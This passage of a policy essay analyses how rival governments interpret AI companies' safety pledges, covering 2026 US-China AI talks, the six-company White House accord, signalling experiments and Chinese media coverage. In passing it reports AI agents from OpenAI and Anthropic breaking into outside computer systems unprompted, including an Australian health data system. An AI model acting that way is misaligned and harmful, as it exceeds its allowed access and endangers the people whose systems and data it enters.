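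The episode also showed that the government could use contracts, rather than censorship, to hurt a company whose restraint it disliked. When it leaves another company's limits on military use alone, its tolerance is therefore slightly more informative than it was in 2025. But companies saw this too, and some may now avoid promising such limits. An observer can't easily tell whether a company that promises none never wanted them or was afraid to announce them.

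### Ten days in September

By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside computer systems without being instructed to, and members of both parties were calling for action. Trump was about to host Xi Jinping. Over about ten days, American companies and officials sent foreign governments several messages about AI that were hard to reconcile.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng made the first contact privately, during trade talks in New York just before the summit. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quoted China's commerce ministry as saying that the two sides had used the talks to hold their first dialogue on AI. According to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), Bessent said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI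 incidents that affected national security.

On Tuesday 22 September, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

The next day, the heads of two leading American AI companies asked the UN Security Council for shared rules. Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to check each other's promises, and after that a global system for raising the alarm. Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He also said OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again.

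On Thursday Trump in effect answered, writing that he and Xi would discuss AI, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. On safeguards, he wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. A few hours later, Xi stood next to him at the White House and said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

Late on Friday the White House published the results of the summit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, quotes both governments' versions. The two countries had established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the technology "Super Intelligence", Trump's new name for it, while the Chinese version still called it AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue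 amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to use the term.

*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes Trump telling reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He also compared fears about AI to other "hoaxes" and explained why he would rather not work with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

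#### Who was speaking for Washington?

A foreign diplomat who treated Amodei and Altman as unofficial spokesmen for Washington would have badly misjudged its position that week. They asked for international rules the day after Trump had rejected them, and he repeated his rejection the day after they spoke. There is no sign that his officials had encouraged them. Their speeches were good evidence of what the two companies wanted to be heard saying, but all they showed about Washington was that it didn't stop them, and it had no ordinary legal means of doing so.

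The companies may not even have spoken for their industry. Roytburg noted that American technology leaders didn't all support them, and that a few rich companies could most easily provide the testing and verification they proposed. Altman's promise to slow down is hard to use as evidence, since only OpenAI can easily tell when it has slowed down and why.

On incident reporting, however, the companies and the government wanted something similar. This doesn't show that the companies spoke for officials or persuaded them. The two men's speeches at the Security Council probably didn't persuade Bessent, the Treasury secretary, because he had already discussed the notification channel with Chinese officials. He could have got the idea from the companies earlier, or they could have heard about his. Either way, an observer learned little from the companies' speeches, because Bessent was making the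 offer to Beijing himself.

The offer is also consistent with a government that prefers speed. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and continued to build nuclear weapons for decades. Two countries in a race have good reason to warn each other about accidents, because one might mistake a rogue AI agent for an attack. Berkowitz pointed out that the agreement also did not specify which incidents would be serious enough to report or what one side would tell the other.

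Roytburg saw the contrast between Bessent's proposal and Trump's speeches as an early sign that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy didn't fully match. The two would be consistent if Trump wanted voters and investors to hear that he would not slow the companies down, while his officials reduced the danger of a crisis. Or the Treasury may have wanted more cooperation than the president did. Chinese officials could investigate this by asking Bessent's team for details and seeing whether the White House let the team answer.

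### What the six companies signed

On the morning of 29 September, Trump said again that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI. He argued that doing so would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese rivals, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, a Reuters report. Later that day, he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

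The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, went through the text, which Trump published on Truth Social. It fills one page, with the signatures on another. Companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should also keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
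2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

Banks use a similar arrangement, in which one team manages a risk, a second checks the first and auditors check both. The design is sensible, but it covers only how a company should supervise its controls, and the company decides how strict they should be. A company could follow all four steps, learn from its auditor that a model was dangerous and still have no duty under the accord to stop training it.

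The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The text lists no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves.

| | Commitments of 2023 | Accord of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 at first, later 16 | 6 |
| The president's part | The White House secured the promises | The president signed the text |
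| Outside checks | Outside testers attack the models | An outside auditor assesses the company's controls |
| Oversight inside the company | Limits on who can reach the weights, and a programme to detect insider threats | A checking team and a board committee |
| Reports to the public | On capabilities, limits, safety tests and risks to society | None among the four layers |
| Link to future law | The companies intended to follow them until regulations covered the same issues | Lawmakers might eventually codify the steps |
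| Penalties | None | None |

The accord specifies more precisely than the 2023 commitments who inside a company must check what, but outsiders would probably find it harder to score because the reports go to the board and not to the public. The year before, Wang and colleagues had recommended that, six months after making a promise, companies publish an account of what they had done.

The accord's omissions are also informative, as were those of the Chinese commitments of December 2024. Five of the six signatories, all but Nvidia, had been among the first to sign the Seoul commitments, which included a promise to stop. The White House brought the six companies together, produced a text without that promise, and put the president's name on it. The drafters may have thought it unnecessary to repeat the Seoul promise, which still stands. But Beijing's institute and Trump's White House each organized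 a pledge weaker than what some of the same companies had already signed abroad, and this is better evidence about the two governments than most of what the pledges contain.

### Why did the White House want it?

The most favourable explanation is that the administration had begun to want safeguards. Trump could have held the meeting without signing anything, and his signature made it harder to call the next rogue agent purely a company's problem. In June he had signed an executive order asking developers to submit certain advanced models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The accord's drafters mentioned future laws, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

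All of this suggests that the administration wanted some safeguards, but not necessarily that it wanted restraint. Even a government that wants AI developed quickly has reasons to prefer models that don't break into customers' computers, and to see powerful models before other people do. Both the June review and the September accord are voluntary, and neither requires a company to build less. Trump said explicitly that week that he didn't want to slow down.

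A second explanation is that the accord was a substitute for regulation. Basu described it as a pact that made self-regulation Washington's official response to a run of alarming safety failures. Senators from both parties had been working on AI legislation, but their efforts had stalled, and Senator Ted Cruz hoped to return to the subject after the November elections. The day before the signing, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the country needed neither a moratorium nor heavy regulation, because with either it would "lose the race to China". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote afterwards that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

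The steel letters of 1968 had a similar origin, and Congress's committees dropped the idea of compulsory quotas once the producers had sent the letters. If the AI accord has the same purpose, it should make the White House less willing to support a bill. The line about codifying the steps suggests the opposite, and Amodei called the accord only "a start". A fair test is whether the administration helps or obstructs a bill that turns the four layers into law. That test may come sooner because of the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections, which *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) mentions among Trump's troubles at home.

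The accord, which came five weeks before the midterms, may also have been a message to American voters. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, about 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, spoke at the White House about the need to build public confidence, according to Open Magazine. A one-page text that the president can post on social media is well suited to reaching voters. If the government had mainly wanted to change how companies behaved, it would probably have cared more about who would read the audits.

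The second and third explanations support each other, since a worried public creates pressure for laws and a visible promise relieves some of that pressure. Together they explain the timing, the missing penalties and the president's remarks better than a new wish for restraint does. Some officials may also be sincerely concerned. But given the approaching election and the bills waiting in the Senate, an administration that preferred speed would have been about as likely to arrange such an accord as one that preferred restraint. The accord is therefore weak evidence of which this administration prefers, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

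#### Was any of it addressed to Beijing?

The accord's published terms don't address any foreign state. They include no offer that depends on what other countries' companies do, no invitation to join and no way for foreigners to check compliance. On the morning he introduced the accord, Trump also explained why he wouldn't cooperate with Xi on governing AI, which suggests he didn't mean the accord to reassure Beijing. His signature didn't commit the United States under the legal tests for adopting a promise.

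Chinese officials could still treat the accord as an index, in Jervis's sense. The White House chose a document with no limits on development even under public pressure for safety, and that choice is a fairly good guide to what Washington would accept in autumn 2026.

Chinese leaders who wanted to know whether Washington would exchange information about dangerous models also had a better source than the companies' pledges. They could ask at the official dialogue, which was due to continue within weeks.

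### Did the November dialogue take place?

The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government promised it "in November".

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. This went beyond the notification channel, and Bessent was a cabinet member who would attend the meeting. His speech is therefore stronger evidence than the accord of what the American government was willing to discuss.

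A week later, the talks had still not taken place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public explanation of who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific countries. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. It also mentions an agreement to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, but no session of the AI dialogue. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. Xinhua's account mentions no such agreement,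 although Beijing would have had good reason to publicise one. At the same summit, Trump again opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The presidents discussed AI in November, but no one has confirmed that the dialogue itself met. Officials announced the September session only some days after it took place, so they may have held one in Shenzhen without announcing it. They may also have counted the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange, or let the date pass.

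A missed date would be only weak evidence that either side had lost interest, because the dialogue began as part of the trade talks and trade officials were busy with other matters that month. Ng described new friction over American restrictions on advanced AI chips. BigGo Finance reported that Washington had tightened them just before the leaders met. The restrictions are probably the most informative thing Washington did that month, because they cost American chip companies sales and came right before a meeting the administration wanted to go well. They suggest that the administration cared a great deal about staying ahead of China, as Trump had been saying since September.

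## How do rival governments read such pledges, and where do they go wrong?

Officials already trust or distrust a rival government when they read its companies' pledges, and survey experiments suggest that this affects what they learn from the pledges. The worked examples so far leave out this effect because the observer in them is impartial.

### Who believes a reassuring signal?

Theories of costly signals usually treat the cost as a property of the signal, so everyone who sees it should draw much the same conclusion. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) tested this in two survey experiments on the American public, using the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme. The people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their minds, so costly signals widened the differences in opinion.

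Some of this could happen without bias. A signal with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises an even-handed observer's belief from 10% to 18%, from 50% to 67%, or from 90% to 95%, so the undecided should move most. A larger shift among the least worried is harder to explain without bias, and Kertzer and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's tendency to accept evidence that fits their views and dismiss the rest. In a divided government, a foreign company's pledge might encourage the officials who already wanted talks without persuading the others.

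People also believe bad news about a rival more easily than good news. *Quick on the Draw* (2022), a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, found that mobilising a small part of a foreign army convinced participants that the country was hostile, but removing even a large part did not convince them that it was conciliatory. Trusting a hostile state can be disastrous, which is a reason to act carefully but not to underestimate the evidence.

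The home government's reputation can matter more than the size of its gesture. In April and May 2021, researchers asked 4,575 American adults to imagine that Russia's president was closing military bases in the Arctic in 2027. Half read that he favoured military solutions and half that he favoured diplomacy. In one version the United States was the stronger power in the region, and Russia closed either one or five of its seven bases.

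When Russia closed one base, about 30% of participants wanted the United States to close some of its own if the president was a hawk, and about 46% if he was a dove. Participants were also 31 percentage points more likely to believe that the dove wanted peace than that the hawk did. Closing five bases instead of one raised overall support for responding in kind from 37% to 45%. Support was still 12 points lower for the hawk than for the dove, and the researchers could not rule out that the gap had stayed the same.

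In the other version, Russia started with nine bases to America's seven. Russia's closing one base persuaded only 18% of participants to respond in kind, and the president's reputation made almost no difference. Closing seven persuaded 44%, probably because that left the United States stronger in the region.

If these results apply to AI, a government that has loudly promised to win the race will struggle to reassure anyone, even if its companies make a fairly bold pledge. A rival that believes it is behind may also ignore a sincere pledge that does nothing to narrow the gap, and most company pledges do nothing to narrow it. The comparison is loose, though, because the imaginary president was closing his own bases, while these pledges come from companies.

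#### Does it matter who delivers the message?

A government might hope that a private person will be more persuasive than a politician, and *Credible Surrogates* (2026) gives this idea some support. In two experiments on appeals for American intervention abroad, participants responded more favourably to fictional surrogates than to real politicians, and think-tank staff and human rights advocates were effective. But the fictional surrogates had no record for participants to dislike, so the comparison can't show how much of their advantage came from being outside government. The experiments also tested appeals for intervention, which are very different from promises of restraint.

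*US image abroad* (Agadjanian and colleagues, 2018), a Dartmouth College summary of a survey experiment in Japan, concluded that the content of American policy messages may affect opinions of the United States more than the speaker does. If the same is true of AI companies' pledges, having a popular chief executive announce a pledge would not help much if the pledge had little content.

None of these experiments tested a company's promise, and even the evidence on reassurance between states is thin, as Yoder and Haynes (2020) pointed out in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*.

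#### Are officials any different?

In the Arctic experiments, participants who resembled political elites in age, gender, education, income and interest in politics reacted no differently from the rest, with few exceptions. Joshua Kertzer also found, in a separate review of past experiments, that elites and ordinary people usually respond similarly to such tests.

Officials do have intelligence reports, which could make them rely less on a leader's reputation. But someone who has spent 20 years studying a rival probably has firmer opinions than a survey participant, and firm opinions made people resist reassurance in the Iran experiments. Most of this research also studied Americans, so it is a better guide to Washington's likely mistakes than to Beijing's.

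### Can several weak signals add up?

CSET calls sending more than one signal "multivalent signalling" and warns that the signals can contradict as well as reinforce each other. It advises government and business leaders to fit their signals into a coherent strategy, partly because companies may count the costs of a commitment differently from governments. It also recommends that policymakers practise with signals in tabletop exercises and discuss them with competitor nations, since officials who misjudge what a technology can do may misread a promise about it.

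This is good advice for a sincere government, but a bluffing one can follow it too. A minister who repeats a company's promise adds little evidence of the government's intentions unless a government that prefers speed would have found it harder to repeat. Observers can learn more when a government contradicts its companies, as when Trump rejected the global AI rules that Amodei and Altman were requesting.

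Patell and Guest considered the harder problem of how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use overwhelming AI power to threaten their survival. An aggressive government could keep its promises until it had that power, so only a penalty larger than everything it stood to gain would deter it from breaking them. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Rivals may also expect a type shift, in which even a sincere government changes its aims once domination becomes possible.

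They thought major policy efforts combined with technical breakthroughs might make restraint credible even to a rival that was certain the United States would gain such power. Making restraint credible is much easier if the rival is unsure that such power is possible or that the United States will get it. Companies could help with some of the listed measures, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave.

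A rival is easier to reassure when it thinks the United States is less likely to gain overwhelming power. Suppose a rival will attack if it sees more than a 5% chance that the United States will gain such power and use it against the rival. The rival is 70% confident that the United States would show restraint. If it is certain that the United States will gain the power, that confidence has to rise to 95% to prevent an attack. If it sees only a 20% chance that the United States will gain the power, 75% is enough.

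A weak signal, with a likelihood ratio of 1.3, would raise the rival's confidence from 70% to 75%. Raising it to 95% would take eight independent signals of that strength, and signals are unlikely to be independent if one office arranges several of them.

### Washington and Zhipu

On 15 January 2025, less than a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department announced it was adding Zhipu and several of its subsidiaries to the Entity List. Companies need a licence to send American goods and technology to organisations on the list. Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments eight months earlier and the Chinese industry pledge only weeks before.

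The department said it acted because Zhipu and its subsidiaries were advancing China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. The department did not mention either pledge in its public explanation.

Officials may never have considered the pledges. Several departments, including Commerce, State and Defense, decide on listings together and don't publish their discussions. The Commerce Department knew about the Seoul commitments because it housed the American AI safety institute, but nothing public shows that anyone consulted the institute.

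Even if officials had studied the Seoul pledge closely, it should not have changed their decision much. Zhipu had promised to control severe risks, not to refuse military customers, so it could keep the pledge and still help the Chinese armed forces, as it was accused of doing. The listing is therefore poor evidence that Washington misread the pledge.

If officials had spared Zhipu because of its promise, they would have credited it with something it had not yet done, and still had not done later in 2025.

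The listing may still have affected what other Chinese companies expected from signing. Zhipu, the only Chinese company that signed at the Seoul summit, was under American export restrictions within a year. An executive at another company could easily conclude that signing a Western-backed pledge brought no goodwill from Washington, even though the listing and the pledge concerned different things. American officials could have reduced this risk with little effort by explaining that the listing was about military work and that they still welcomed Zhipu's safety promises.

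### Chinese television and the White House accord

China's state broadcaster, CCTV, covered the September 2026 accord at least twice within a week. Its first report, *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026), was neutral. It listed the executives who had signed, summarised the accord's terms, and cited American media reports that the promises were voluntary and carried no penalties. The headline called the accord a "self-discipline" agreement.

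A longer feature on 5 October, 央视新闻's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), was much more critical. It showed Trump renaming the technology and joking that "artificial" meant fake, like the media. It also reported that the text below his signature misspelled his country's name, and that internet users had mocked the supposed geniuses who signed it for not noticing.

The companies came across as powerful, careless and close to the president. Viewers learned that Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang sat beside Trump at the White House lunch, and that both had been at the head table for Xi's state banquet in the same room five days earlier. The programme also said that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government health data system in June. OpenAI did not notice until August and did not tell Australia until September.

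央视新闻 then offered two explanations for the accord. The first was electoral pressure, citing a poll in which 62% of respondents thought AI was developing too fast. It attributed the second to unnamed analysts, who said strategic elites in both Silicon Valley and Washington believed that whoever won superintelligence would win the era. On this account, loose self-regulation was really meant to preserve American technological dominance, not to control risk.

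The electoral explanation is plausible, and American reporters had made similar points. The claim that companies and officials shared a plan is much weaker, because earlier that year the administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The programme also covered the Security Council meeting of 23 September but quoted only the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It left out the appeals by Amodei and Altman for shared rules, which were the best evidence that the companies and the president disagreed.

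The programme also did not mention that Chinese companies' pledges are likewise voluntary and carry no penalties. If loose self-regulation proved that a government wanted dominance, it would prove that the Chinese government wanted it too.

Chinese readers have confused American companies with the American state before. Patell and Guest quote research on Chinese military writers who treated the success of AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. DeepMind was based in London and belonged to an American company. Readers who make this mistake will overestimate how much a company's pledge reveals about Washington, whether they find the pledge reassuring or sinister.

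The feature is better evidence of what Beijing was content for Chinese viewers to hear than of what officials concluded in private. Chinese state media had a low opinion of the companies' accord but welcomed the official agreement on an incident channel, a promise that the American government had made itself, as an important breakthrough. The feature quoted an OpenAI executive in favour of a hotline and Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society, who understood that the channel was already operating. It ended by calling for cooperation between the two countries.

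The Malaysian newspaper The Star also gave the accord less weight than Trump's own words. Its article *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) put his refusal in the headline and the accord in the line below.

### What each mistake costs

A government that mistakes a company's marketing for state policy might lift controls on chips or delay its own safety rules for foreign models too soon, then discover that the other government never intended to slow down. By then, it could not take back any chips its rival had already installed.

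A rival government that dismisses a real opening loses a possible agreement. It also weakens advocates of restraint in the home state, because their opponents can say that the rival gave nothing in return. The next pledge may then be weaker, or never come.

Officials have a personal reason to prefer ignoring a sincere offer to trusting a rival that cheats. If the rival cheats, everyone can see who was wrong, whereas ignoring a sincere offer usually leaves no event to investigate. Together with the public's readiness to believe the worst of rivals, this probably makes governments miss more opportunities to cooperate than they should.

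An observer needs stronger evidence for some responses than for others. Suppose it could offer to compare safety tests, which would gain it 2 if the home state prefers restraint and lose it 1 if the state prefers speed. The offer is worth making if the observer thinks the probability that the state prefers restraint is above 33%. Lifting chip controls might gain 6 or lose 9, so it would require a probability above 60%. In the earlier example of tight control without bluffing, a pledge raised the probability to 46%, which justifies the offer but not lifting the controls. Under loose control, the probability rose only to 32%, slightly too low to justify even the offer.

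### Questions an observer can ask

An observer can use ownership, licensing powers and past interventions to help judge whether the state could have stopped the pledge. If it could not have, the observer should look at what officials chose to do instead.

**Did the state sacrifice anything?** A sacrifice can mean spending money, giving up secrecy, or quarrelling with the generals. The company's own losses are evidence of the state's intentions only if the state shares them.

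An observer can check whether the home state's officials have repeated the company's promise. Repeating it to a domestic audience that dislikes restraint is stronger evidence of the government's intentions than repeating it to foreign visitors. The observer can also ask the home state's diplomats about it directly.

A rival government should check whether the state's conduct has changed, as well as the firm's. It should decide beforehand what it expects to see and by when, or it will be tempted to find confirmation in whatever happens. It should check again after a change of leadership or a large shift in power.

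| | Soviet seismic stations, 1986 | Zhipu's Seoul pledge, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the state have stopped it? | Yes, and the armed forces wanted it to | Probably | It could have declined to host or sign it |
| Did the state pay anything? | Yes, in secrecy about its test site | Nothing visible | Nothing visible |
| Did officials repeat the promise? | Yes, within six weeks | No, and China did not sign the ministers' statement | The president signed it, but said that week that he would not slow down |
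| Did conduct change? | Nuclear tests resumed in 1987, but cooperation on verification grew | Zhipu had not carried out its promises in 2025, and testing was still not compulsory in China | Too early to tell |

American officials could have answered the first three questions about the Soviet stations by the end of 1986, if they had known about the dispute inside the Soviet leadership. They could not have answered the fourth until the joint measurements of 1988. A government that waits for every answer before responding may miss the opportunity, so it makes sense to respond early with something small that it could lose without serious harm.
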